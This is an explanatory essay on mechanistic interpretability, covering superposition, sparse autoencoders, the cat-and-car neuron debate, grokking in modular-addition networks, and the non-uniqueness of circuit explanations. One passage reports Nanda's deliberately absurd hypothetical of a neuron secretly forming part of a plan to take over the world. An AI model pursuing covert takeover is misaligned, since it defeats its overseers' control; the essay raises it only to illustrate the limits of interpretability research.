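Whether superposition has a lower error depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present independently with probability p, the expected squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving A and B a neuron each and always treating C as absent has an expected error of p. Superposition's error is about 66 times smaller at p = 1%, but slightly larger at p = 50% (0.56 against 0.5). *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a similar pattern in toy models, which give dedicated neurons to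 the most common and important features and use superposition more for the rare ones.

This explanation seemed to fit the cat-and-car neuron well. Cats' faces and car fronts rarely fill the same photograph, so a network short of neurons could use one neuron for both with little interference. On this account, the two have nothing else in common, and knowing one thing a neuron responds to is almost no help in predicting the others.

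But a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence for superposition. If a layer stores two features in two neurons along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, yet the features don't interfere because their directions are perpendicular. More simply, the neuron may respond to only one concept. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a model's concepts needn't be ones people already know, so a researcher who looks at a few examples may miss what they share.

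### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curves

If superposition is right, single neurons are the wrong things to study, and researchers need to recover the feature directions instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. It takes a layer's n activations, h, and rewrites them using a dictionary of m directions, where m is usually much larger than n:

z = ReLU(W_e·h + b_e)

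ĥ = W_d·z + b_d.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W_d are the dictionary's directions, usually fixed at length 1, and z gives the amount of each one. Training adjusts all the W and b values to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ |z_j|.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the activations. The second penalises large amounts, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

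In the example above, the penalty favours the right dictionary. Representing feature B with the two neurons' own axes takes amounts of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37, while a dictionary direction that points along B takes only 1. But the penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly the feature is present. With only that direction in use, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2 rather than the true value of 1.

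In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. The Circuits researchers had found a family of neurons there that respond to curves, but it had gaps. Using the autoencoders, Gorton found more curve detectors that filled gaps and that nobody could see by examining neurons one at a time. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings.

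This result is good evidence that a list of single neurons can leave things out. It less clearly supports superposition in the strong sense, where unrelated things share neurons, because a missing curve detector might be a combination of neighbouring curve detectors, which are closely related. The result also concerns early layers, while the cat-and-car neuron is much deeper.

Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders has since cooled. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a commentary from September 2026, describes how different teams got different dictionaries from the same model and how features that looked well defined turned out to be vague. Autoencoders can also find interpretable-looking features in networks with random weights. These problems made it more attractive to return to studying the neurons themselves.

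### A V-shape neuron

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of 15 October 2026, that the field gave up on neurons too early. He co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, an American interpretability research company. He writes that he opened the familiar grid of cat and car images and, for the first time, spent a few seconds wondering what one thing they might have in common, and his answer was a V shape.

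According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases matter more than the original images, because the label "cat faces or car fronts" gives no reason to expect a response to flames or pool tables. A car with a rounded front would be an even better test, because the neuron should respond to it under the old label but not under the new label, "V shapes". The old feature visualisations are consistent with the new label, since a cat's face and a car front can both contain a V.

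Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each detecting a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He also withdraws his reading of the circuit in which a car detector feeds into dog neurons. If the network were storing the car in those dog neurons, later neurons would have to read the combination back out, and he finds none that do. He knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

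He proposes "recursive generalization" instead of superposition: during training, a neuron learns to detect new things by building on what it already detects. One language-model neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think its meanings were unrelated.

A long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so the idea is testable only if researchers can watch the meanings appear in the right order, or if it predicts something that superposition doesn't. Cammarata offers both kinds of evidence. He says the growth pattern has held wherever he has watched neurons develop, including in the least interpretable neurons he could find when he retrained the original InceptionV1 design.

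Cammarata's experiments on network size are more persuasive. If networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they run out of neurons, small networks should have many such neurons. He trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had coarser concepts instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. The improvements changed the architecture but not the model size or training data. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but he judges 99–100% of the neurons in the improved network's last layer easily interpretable.

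This suggests InceptionV1's particular design caused much of the mixing of unrelated features in its neurons. It doesn't rule out superposition in other networks. People also still have to judge what counts as "easily interpretable".

### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata's figures for language models attracted the most attention:

| Network and date | Criterion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
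| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |

The 2023 figure comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. A language model wrote an explanation of each neuron, and the explanation's score measured how well a model could predict the neuron's activations from it. A low score could mean that the neuron responded to a mix of unrelated things, or that the explanation was bad. The newer figures measure something different, because they count neurons judged to have one main meaning.

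The 70% figure, which Hindustan Times reports, is for the same model as the 1.7% figure. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the difference. Better tools and a different criterion could each explain it, but the two percentages don't show how much each contributed.

The 90% figure is for a different model, and it counts poles rather than neurons. A neuron in a model like Qwen3-32B can have positive or negative activations, and each side is a pole. A neuron whose positive side responds to ships and whose negative side responds to recipes would have two clean poles but two unrelated meanings. Also, if 90% of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have two clean poles. Cammarata estimates that about another 7% of poles have two related jobs and that 2–4% are not yet understood.

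The result also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting the weak activations gives the neuron more meanings, though related ones. Cammarata says all this in a footnote. He added an overall number partly because early readers felt lost without one, and he calls the audits preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz likewise warns on his blog, thezvi, that the jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. He thinks the work is an important update on how models form concepts, but not a sign that interpretability is about to be solved.

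### Objections and later tests

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he doesn't think the work significantly changes the overall picture.

Cammarata's essay partly answers this. He thinks it matters little whether two closely related idioms count as one thing, and much more why they share a neuron. This seems right, because finding one meaning helps a researcher find the others if they are related, but not under superposition. However, if related meanings count as one job, "one main job" is a weaker claim than the headline percentage suggests.

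*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, published on 10 November, relies less on judgements about meaning. The researchers studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped the neuron's activations by the role they play. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

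They then tested whether short descriptions of neurons could predict their behaviour. Given a description, a language model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, because random text seldom contains anything similar to what the neuron detects. In a similar test with photographs, the description "cat faces or car fronts" might also do well, even if the neuron actually responds to V shapes.

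A harder test was to remove a neuron and replace its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage, so the descriptions capture much, but not all, of what the strong activations do.

Tigges and colleagues defend their focus on strong activations with another ablation. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers on every run, its loss rose by only 2.9%. This is good evidence that weak activations contribute little on average, though rare behaviours could still depend on them.

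testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a related concern about the data on which researchers study neurons. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what models will do in unfamiliar situations, and a description that fits familiar text may not hold there. For the same reason, InceptionV1's V-shape label needs images outside the usual photographs of cats and cars.

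*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to a language model's output rather than what they respond to. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still respond to unrelated inputs on different occasions, so the result doesn't settle whether Nanda's standard or Cammarata's is better. It does suggest that a neuron can have a simple effect on the output even when the inputs it responds to seem unrelated.

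### What a correct label would tell

If "V shape" is exactly right, a researcher could predict which pictures activate the neuron, including ones nobody has tried, but not what the network does with that activation. InceptionV1 might use V shapes to recognise cats, to reject snails, or hardly at all, and finding out requires examining the outgoing weights or ablating the neuron. The label does make some external tests easier to think of. For example, if the neuron raises the score for cats, the network may mistake fox faces or V-shaped flames for cats.

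A label can also correctly describe the inputs that activate a neuron but miss the neuron's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" both when the model is asked about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description, based on when it activates, doesn't mention "John".

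Nanda also worries that a neuron's label may describe only part of what it does, and that researchers can't guarantee they have the whole picture. In his deliberately absurd example, which Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons make about 50 million pairs, and most decisions involve far more than two neurons. Cammarata hopes that each neuron someone understands narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, so the work gets easier as it goes on. That may well be true, but while many neurons remain unexplained, researchers could still miss part of what a neuron does.

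Partial labels can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons chosen by their inputs and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

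## Modular addition: a flat test loss and two algorithms behind one score

It is hard to settle what the cat-and-car neuron detects, partly because nobody can list all the pictures it might be shown. For several years, researchers have also studied small networks whose inputs can all be listed. These networks add two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 modulo p, which means adding them, dividing by p and keeping the remainder. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 9, which leaves 2. There are only p² possible pairs, and the right answer to each is known, so researchers can check a network on every input.

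### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of operations like this one, with some entries missing. The networks had to fill in the missing entries from the rest, as in a sudoku. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4.

In the most dramatic example, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on that half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly everything right. Power and colleagues call this late jump "grokking".

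During the wait, the out-of-sample loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. Engineers usually take a rising test loss as a sign that a network is memorising its training data, and they stop training. That would have been a mistake here, because the network went on to solve the task.

But with some more complicated operations, the network never generalised in the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table. In another task, where the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the training and test curves moved together. Perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy therefore don't show whether test accuracy will later jump.

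### Adding numbers by turning a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, looked inside a network that groks. Their main network adds modulo 113 and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It is a transformer with a single layer, made up of four attention heads, which move information between input positions, and 512 neurons. They worked out that the finished network adds numbers in roughly this way:

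1. It turns each number into a point on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, a becomes the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p. The list of numbers that represents an input symbol is its embedding.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two points into the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using the trigonometric identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).
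3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights turn these into cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right remainder.
4. The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds up the results.

If every frequency has the same weight, the score for answer c is:

score(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The remainder needs no separate calculation, because going all the way round a circle leads back to the same point. With p = 7 and k = 1, the number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7 degrees. Together they make 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of the number 2. The scores for 5 + 4 are:

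| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer leads the runners-up by only 0.38. With both frequencies, it leads by 1.60, because the wrong answers that score high on one circle score low on the other. The benefit is much larger when p is 113. Any single frequency then gives a lead of 0.0015, which a little noise would erase. The five frequencies that this network uses, with equal weights, give a lead of about 2.4.

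### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings, which rewrites any pattern over the numbers 0 to 112 as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were substantially present, and later parts of the network made significant use of just five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The sixth shows that a pattern can be plainly visible in the weights but contribute little to the answer.

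They then followed the calculation forwards. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula made from waves of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. The weights from the neurons to the answers had only ten important directions, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, the neurons' activations closely matched the cosine or sine of w(a + b), as the algorithm requires. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's about 1.4 million scores.

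All of this is observation, so they also intervened on the network and measured the loss:

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 433 neurons replaced with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Scores reduced to the five key frequencies | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Neuron activations reduced to the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The ten directions removed | 5.27 |

The last row is the most important. Without those ten directions, the network does worse than one that gives all 113 answers equal probability, which would have a loss of 4.73. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

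The remaining rows differ by amounts too small to matter in practice. Still, reducing the scores to the key frequencies lowers the loss by 70%, whereas a perfect description of the network would leave it unchanged. The network must therefore contain something else that the description omits and that slightly raises the loss.

The evidence shows convincingly that the network depends on five frequencies and that its output weights use the cosine and sine of the sum. It is weaker on how the attention heads and neurons produce that cosine and sine, which other researchers later disputed.

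### Restricted and excluded loss

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much of the algorithm was already present at earlier stages of training. They defined two new losses for this. To compute either one, they first rewrote the network's scores for all 12,769 pairs as sums of waves in a and b.

Restricted loss is the loss measured after deleting everything except the constant term and the waves of a + b at the five key frequencies. If it is low, the trigonometric algorithm gives the right answers on its own.

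Excluded loss, by contrast, is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. A memorised table should involve all frequencies to a similar degree, so a network that relies on memory can lose five of them and still do well. Excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm, even for pairs it had memorised.

Each epoch is a single training step here. The measures divide the run into three phases:

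| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

So for 8,000 epochs the algorithm was forming while the test loss barely moved, presumably because the memorised part of the network still dominated its answers to new pairs. The loss dropped suddenly when training removed the memorised part. The test loss measured the network's performance correctly throughout, but it didn't show how the network was changing.

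Nanda and colleagues think the change is driven by weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Once the training loss is near zero, weight decay pushes the network towards solutions that give the same answers with smaller weights, and the trigonometric algorithm needs smaller weights than a memorised table. The sum of squared weights did fall during circuit formation, and it fell more sharply during cleanup. Barez and colleagues note that a version of this theory, with competing memorising and generalising circuits, correctly predicted new effects such as "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised stops generalising.

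In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, a technique that discourages complicated solutions. That can't be a general rule, because the network in Power and colleagues' division example grokked without weight decay. They also allowed a million training steps, 25 times as many as Nanda and colleagues, so weight decay may sometimes only make grokking happen sooner.

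Both new losses require only the network's scores. The five frequencies also stand out in a Fourier transform of the finished network's scores, so an outsider who could query every pair might have found them without looking inside. Querying every pair is possible only because the task is so small. The weights and activations gave the researchers good reason to believe that the network computes with these waves, and that the waves weren't just a convenient summary of its output.

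A more serious limitation is that computing the restricted loss at epoch 5,000 requires knowing which frequencies the network will use at epoch 14,000. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing the frequencies in advance, but this measure rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already dropping. The sum of squared weights falls earlier and is trivial to compute, but it doesn't show what is forming in the network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

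### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this algorithm the Clock because it works like adding hours on a clock face. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they argue that many networks use a different algorithm. They compared two transformers that add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to give its inputs equal weight. Both reach 100% accuracy.

Fixing the attention matters because the identities in the Clock multiply something that depends on a by something that depends on b. Ordinary attention can do this, since it multiplies the inputs by weights that themselves depend on the inputs. With fixed attention, the network can only add the two embeddings and pass the result to its neurons. It then follows what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm:

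1. Place a and b on a circle, as the Clock does.
2. Take the midpoint between them, which is cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).
3. Work out which line through the centre of the circle the midpoint lies on.

The two numbers in the large brackets give a direction that depends only on a + b, so all input pairs (a, b) with the same answer have midpoints on the same line. The lines for the different answers divide the disc into slices, hence the name. The network can identify the line using only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. Neurons compute absolute values easily, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

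The factor in front of the brackets is a weakness. It depends on a − b and is close to zero when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. This factor carries over into the scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

In the p = 7 example with k = 1, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both leave the remainder 2, and under the Clock the right answer leads by 0.38 in both cases. Under the Pizza, it leads by 0.34 for 5 + 4 but only 0.08 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle. Adding k = 2 raises the lead for 6 + 3 to 0.76, because 6 and 3 are neighbours on the second circle.

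The real networks behave in much the same way. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network's embeddings to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while the network with ordinary attention still got 100%. On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

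To classify large numbers of networks automatically, they defined two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares the effects on a score of small changes to the two embeddings. With Q for the score of some answer, and E_a and E_b for the embeddings of a and b, it is:

average of the cosine similarity between ∂Q/∂E_a and ∂Q/∂E_b.

A network that uses only the sum of the embeddings responds identically to a change in either, which gives 100%. Distance irrelevance is about the score of the correct answer and how much it depends on a − b:

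(average spread among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread among all pairs).

Spread here means standard deviation. The ratio is 0 if the correct answer's score depends only on a − b, and close to 1 if a − b has no effect on it.

| Measure | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

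Distance irrelevance again needs only the scores, so an external tester who saw the scores and thought to sort them by a − b could tell these two networks apart. The answers alone would not be enough, because the two networks, like He and colleagues' parity networks, give the same answer to every possible input. The difference between them helps to predict which sums a network would get wrong first if someone compressed or damaged it.

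Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks whose attention was only partly fixed. These networks tended to use the Pizza when the share of ordinary attention was low and the Clock when it was high, with a fairly sharp switch between the two. In wider networks, the switch came at a higher share. Some networks may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

These results cover only networks whose embeddings form nearly perfect circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In the others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of them to future work. The exact shares depend on their strict criterion and on how they trained the networks. Still, these low shares seem more worrying for interpretability than the existence of a second algorithm, because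 they mean that many networks solve even this task in ways that neither algorithm clearly describes.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same general plan. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. For example, many numbers below 91 leave 3 when divided by 7, and many leave 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

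On their account, each frequency supplies a rough clue of this kind. Before ReLU, a typical neuron in the first layer computes:

cos(wa + s) + cos(wb + t),

where s and t are fixed shifts. The neuron is active when the right answer lies in a certain region of that frequency's circle. One region contains many candidates, but a handful of frequencies together leave only one. The clues are approximate because a prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by.

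Under this account, the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of p, and McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain networks without attention. When they trained networks to add modulo 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that divide 66 exactly. They could replace the neurons in plain networks of up to four layers with simple waves and keep 100% accuracy, but the later layers of transformers required more complicated formulas.

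This is compatible with the formulas that Nanda and colleagues fitted to their neurons, even though those formulas include products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb). They fitted the neurons' outputs after ReLU, while McCracken and colleagues describe the inputs to ReLU, and applying ReLU to a sum of two waves can create such products. A formula that allows products also fits well when few are present. The successful replacement of 433 neurons was therefore not strong evidence about how the network produces the products.

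Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, doesn't arise in practice. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair (a, b) activates each neuron most. With both fixed and ordinary attention, a and b were usually close together. On a standard measure of the difference between distributions, these two designs were only 0.02 apart, while a plain network that adds the embeddings was 0.10 from one and 0.12 from the other.

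They also downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and, in each, looked at the inputs to a group of first-layer neurons with the same frequency. In both networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation and the points formed a disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. Only a design that receives the two embeddings side by side, without adding them, produced a different shape, a torus (the surface of a doughnut). The two shapes are closely related, because the disc is a flattened projection of the torus.

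This is good evidence that the two kinds of network begin in almost the same way. Their outputs still differ, though. Zhong and colleagues found that the scores of one network depend strongly on a − b and those of the other much less. McCracken and colleagues make a fair comparison with a standard graph-search method, which stays the same whether a programmer stores the data in a list or a queue. Someone who wants to know which sums have the weakest scores needs the detailed description, but the general plan is more useful for guessing what a new design will learn. Research teams have had similar disagreements about networks trained on other group operations.

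### Is the task too small?

An obvious objection is that this work explains a toy problem. The network has one layer, the researchers can list every input, and the mathematics of modular addition is old. Anyone who knows that mathematics would think of trying a Fourier transform, and Power and colleagues had already seen circles in their networks' output weights. Researchers have no comparable guide to which patterns to look for in a network that recognises sarcasm or plans a journey. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a network with a Fourier circuit for modular addition need not have an equally clean circuit for language or reasoning. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a lot of manual work and their measures are specific to small networks on this task.

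The objection is stronger because researchers still disagree about how these networks add, even with the advantages of a known answer. McCracken and colleagues don't know why networks with trainable embeddings or extra layers use far fewer frequencies, and they openly wonder whether everyone has missed something.

 The difficulty on realistic tasks is likely to be much greater.

The late jump also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) made networks grok on images, language and molecules, and eliminated grokking on arithmetic tasks. They trace grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. This suggests that grokking depends more on training conditions than on the subject, but it doesn't show that researchers could recover a neat algorithm from the networks trained on images, language or molecules.

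The finding more relevant to language models is that internal changes can come before changes in behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which attention heads that follow sentence structure appeared before a model improved on a grammar test, and suppressing that attention pattern delayed the improvement. In another, the circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge had stopped improving. But they caution that nearly all such evidence is retrospective, like the restricted loss, and that nobody has shown that the quantitative results on grokking carry over to large language models.

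*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) begins to address the problem of hindsight. It studies induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, which depends on an attention head focused on the previous word. Using saved copies of public language models, the researchers fixed their thresholds before checking two model families they had not yet examined. In all three families they studied, the previous-word head appeared before the ability did. They also compared this internal warning with one based on the loss, using the best threshold for the loss that could be chosen in hindsight. The internal warning came earlier in four of five sets of models, although the loss did better than the researchers had predicted.

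*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports a way to forecast an ability without testing for it. The researchers compared function vectors, which are patterns of activation that represent a task, in models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. Tasks with similar vectors had similar learning curves, so the researchers could predict the curves for new combinations of tasks. But they also found that different models acquire abilities in much the same order. An engineer might therefore get a reasonable forecast from when an earlier model learned the same abilities, without examining any activations.

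A model can also represent a distinction before its output reflects it. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes could identify the correct one of two possible next words from a language model's activations before the model's output favoured that word. The gap was largest early in training. In small models, changing how fast the output layer learned affected when a distinction reached the output, but the final losses differed by at most 0.06. These tests involve choices between two words, so they don't show that a model has a complete but hidden ability.

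Better behavioural tests can also reveal some of these changes. Barez and colleagues describe a score for how much a language model benefits from earlier text. The score is the model's loss on the 500th word or word fragment of a passage minus its loss on the 50th. It changes abruptly when induction appears, while the overall loss shows only a small bump. This test requires no access to the model's insides, but it detects the ability only once the model has it.

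## One network, several explanations

Researchers disagreed about the Clock and the Pizza even when they examined the same two networks. If several mechanisms can produce the same test score, several explanations may also fit the same network and pass the checks researchers normally apply.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for a computer to go through the possible explanations one by one. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and 18 connections.

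### Two ways to search

An explanation in their sense consists of an algorithm and the places in the network where each of its steps happens. Researchers usually look for one part and then the other.

Some start with the place. They delete some of the neurons and connections and run the rest as a network of its own. The remaining circuit passes if it has a circuit error of zero:

circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs on which circuit and full network agree).

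They then read each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by choosing a cut-off above which its activation counts as 1. This interpretation passes if every neuron's value follows from the values of the neurons that feed into it.

Others start with an algorithm, such as "A or B, but not both", and look for neurons that hold its intermediate results. To test a candidate set of neurons, they replace its activations with those from another input, as He and colleagues did with the parity networks. The network's output should then change exactly as the algorithm's output would under the same swap. Méloux and colleagues required this to hold for every swap.

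| | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| XOR example | 85 circuits, with 535.8 interpretations each on average | 159 placements of two algorithms |
| Median number of explanations, two neurons per hidden layer | 38 | 8 |
| Median number of explanations, five neurons per hidden layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |
| Networks with exactly one explanation | None | Under 2% |

The medians come from additional networks trained on various logic gates, excluding networks for which the search found no explanation. Méloux and colleagues skipped the larger circuits to keep the search manageable, so the circuit-first counts are too low. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 passing circuits in its last few layers alone.

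These numbers overstate the disagreement. For one circuit in another XOR network, the paper lists all 24 interpretations, and many differ only in cases that never occur. In all 24, one first-layer neuron computes NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) and the other computes NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). NOR is never 1 while NAND is 0, so a later neuron labelled "NAND or NOR" has the same value on every input as one labelled "NAND". If interpretations with the same cut-offs count as one, only six remain.

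Some of the remaining differences come from requiring every neuron to be described as a logic gate. One neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are. With a low cut-off it is a NAND gate, and with a high one it is a NOR gate. Both labels are accurate, but it would be better to say that the neuron roughly counts the ones.

### Spare parts and stricter tests

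Redundancy causes a more serious ambiguity. The earlier network adds the outputs of two hidden neurons, each of which copies the cue x1. Either neuron alone gives the right sign on every input, so each neuron and the pair are all circuits with zero error. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between the single neurons, and both answers are misleading because the network uses the two together.

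We can decide between the explanations by running the network with x1 = +1 but replacing one neuron's value with its value from a run with x1 = −1. If that neuron alone carried the cue, the score would turn negative, but it becomes 0. Replacing both neurons' values makes the score −2, as the two-neuron explanation predicts.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends dealing with redundant pathways by testing the network further, especially with targeted interventions. But the algorithm-first search already used swaps as interventions, and 159 placements still passed. The paper also warns that redundant pathways may matter only in some contexts. If so, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate them.

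Harder tasks may also reduce the number of explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several logic gates at once, the number fell as they went from one gate to four, but did not fall significantly beyond that. They also suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, which would count against the single-neuron circuits above.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

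Perhaps it doesn't matter how many explanations pass if they all make the right predictions. Méloux and colleagues take this possibility seriously and compare it with classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results.

The comparison works for the logic gates that differ only in impossible cases, but not for the redundant neurons. Someone who believes that one of those neurons carries the whole cue will wrongly predict the effect of overwriting it. So the reply holds only for interventions for which the explanations predict the same result.

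*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts this in a form close to the definition of test loss. Let q be a question about the network, such as what it would output if someone set a certain activation to zero. Let D measure how far the explanation's answer is from the network's. The loss of explanation e is then:

L(e) = E[ D(network's answer to q, explanation's answer to q) ], with q drawn from a chosen distribution of questions.

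An explanation therefore has its own out-of-sample loss. Two explanations can have equal losses on the chosen questions but give different answers to other questions, as the networks with two cues did. The paper calls a task identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest loss, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore. If several explanations tie, it recommends reporting all of them.

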